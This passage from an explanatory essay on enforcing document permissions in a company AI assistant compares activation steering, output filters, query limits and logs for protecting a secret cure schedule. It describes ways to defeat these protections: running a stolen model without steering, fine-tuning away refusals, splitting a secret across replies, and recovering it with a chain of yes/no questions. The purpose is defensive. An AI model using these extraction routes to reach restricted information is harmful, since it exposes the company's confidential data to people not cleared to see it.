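1. The firm runs sample questions for each permission group and averages the activations. The average is the group's anchor.
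2. When someone asks a question, the software measures how far the activations are from that person's anchor. If they are close, the model answers normally, and if they are very far away, it refuses.
3. In between, the software moves the activations towards the user's own anchor and slightly away from the others.

If h is the current activation and c is an anchor, the software adds

v = 0.6 (c_own − h) − 0.02 Σ (c_other − h)

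where the sum covers the groups whose information the user may not see. With only two numbers in each list, suppose h is (0, 0), the user's anchor is (1, 0) and one forbidden anchor is (0, 1). The change is then (0.6, −0.02), which is mostly a move towards what the user may see.

*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, adjusts activations only in the few directions that permissions affect most. In one model, 13 of 3,584 directions accounted for 80 per cent of the effect. In ordinary use, the better of the paper's two versions leaked restricted information in 0 per cent of tests on a Llama model and 2.5 per cent on a Qwen model. Putting the access rules in the prompt instead gave rates of 9 and 42 per cent.

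The table shows how the learned methods performed against hostile prompts. Each row comes from a different test, so the results can't be used to rank the methods. Extra time is relative to the same model without access rules.

| Method | Hostile prompts that worked | With rules in the prompt only | Extra time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-trained model deciding whether to allow a request | 30%, or 13% after training on similar prompts | Not reported | Not reported |
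| AAAC | 8–10% | 28–31% | 10–25% |
| PERMIT | 1% | 14% | 4–14% |

The low figures for PERMIT are encouraging, but they come from tests in which the model received a medical record in its prompt and had to withhold parts of it. AAAC used synthetic company questions and models with their original weights. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) also tries to build authorisation into a model, but defines the problem in terms of the prompt, outside context and tools that the model receives. None of this work shows how well steering would hide a cure schedule that the model had learned in fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and recommend their method as an addition to ordinary access control.

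### Why the secret stays in the weights

An assistant trained to answer according to the user's role has to learn the cure schedule so that it can give the schedule to engineers. Further examples teach it to refuse when the prompt labels the user "technician". Engineers and technicians query the same weights, and only the label in the prompt distinguishes them, so anyone who steals the model can type "engineer" and ask for the schedule.

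Steering doesn't remove the knowledge either, since the adjustment happens while the model is answering. Someone who steals the model can run it without the adjustment. Fine-tuning may also weaken a learned refusal. Deeb and Roger used fine-tuning to recover most of the information that unlearning had supposedly removed from a model, and refusal training isn't even designed to remove information.

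The all-documents rule limits what a thief can learn from a stolen model, though it can't prevent the theft. If the company leaves the forty records out of the training data for the model that 600 people use, a thief who wants them would have to get hold of the engineers' model, which the company can keep on a separate server with fewer users.

### Filters on the answers

Many firms already use data loss prevention software, which scans outgoing text for confidential material. It works fairly well for things with a recognisable form, such as credit card numbers. But, as Bhatt and colleagues argue, it can't trace an answer to its source.

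The same words can be harmless or secret depending on their source. Suppose the assistant tells a technician to set an oven to 135 °C. It may have learned this from a routine instruction for drying parts, which everyone is allowed to read, or from a secret schedule. Training on both records changed the same weights, so the software cannot trace the answer to its source.

The coatings maker could still block any answer that contains both temperatures and both times. This would cause few false alarms and might catch an accidental disclosure. But it would miss a disclosure that gave the two stages in separate replies, and it would protect only secrets that the company had thought to list. The list would also need protection, since it would summarize the company's most valuable settings.

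### Query limits and logs

Limiting how many questions each account can ask slows large-scale extraction, but does little to protect a short secret like the cure schedule, which someone might get with one question. If the coatings maker allowed each account 50 questions a day, one account would need 800 days to collect the 40,000 responses in Furukawa and Oprea's poisoning attack, while twenty accounts working together would need 40 days.

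A user can also split one forbidden question into several harmless-looking ones. A technician might ask whether the first stage is hotter than 150 °C, then 125 °C, and so on. Seven yes-or-no answers are enough to find any whole number of degrees between 100 and 200. AAAC was tested on single questions, and Zhang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't track information that builds up over a conversation. A daily question limit low enough to prevent this would make the assistant useless.

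Logs can help a company find out who received a secret and show a court that it took reasonable measures, but they can't prevent a leak. Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain* reports that Copilot keeps an activity history of prompts, responses and citations, which administrators can search.

Logs are less informative when an answer comes from the weights, because there may be no source document to cite. The coatings maker would have to search the answers for the schedule in every form it might take. Whoever reviews the logs may see the schedule, so the company should give that job to someone already cleared for the forty records.

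### What the strict rule leaves open

Even a perfectly enforced all-documents rule controls only who can query a model. One of the fourteen engineers can still copy the schedule from the assistant into an email to a customer, or take it to a competitor. The company faced that risk before it had a model, and it still relies on the same confidentiality agreements and supervision to limit it.

The rule also treats a collection of documents as no more secret than its separate parts. All 600 employees may be allowed to open the 7,960 ordinary records, but nobody is likely to read them all. A model trained on them might learn something like Brown's rule for predicting a failure three weeks ahead, and reveal it to any employee who asks. The company might not want so many people to know Brown's rule, even though they are all cleared for every document. To prevent this, it would have to give the collection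 itself a shorter ACL than the individual records.

Anyone can use a model on a public website, so the rule allows training it only on documents that anyone may read. If the coatings maker offers an assistant to customers with accounts, it can also train that assistant on material those customers may see, such as the data sheet with its single baking temperature. The assistant will have to refer a customer who asks about pinholes on galvanised brackets to an engineer.
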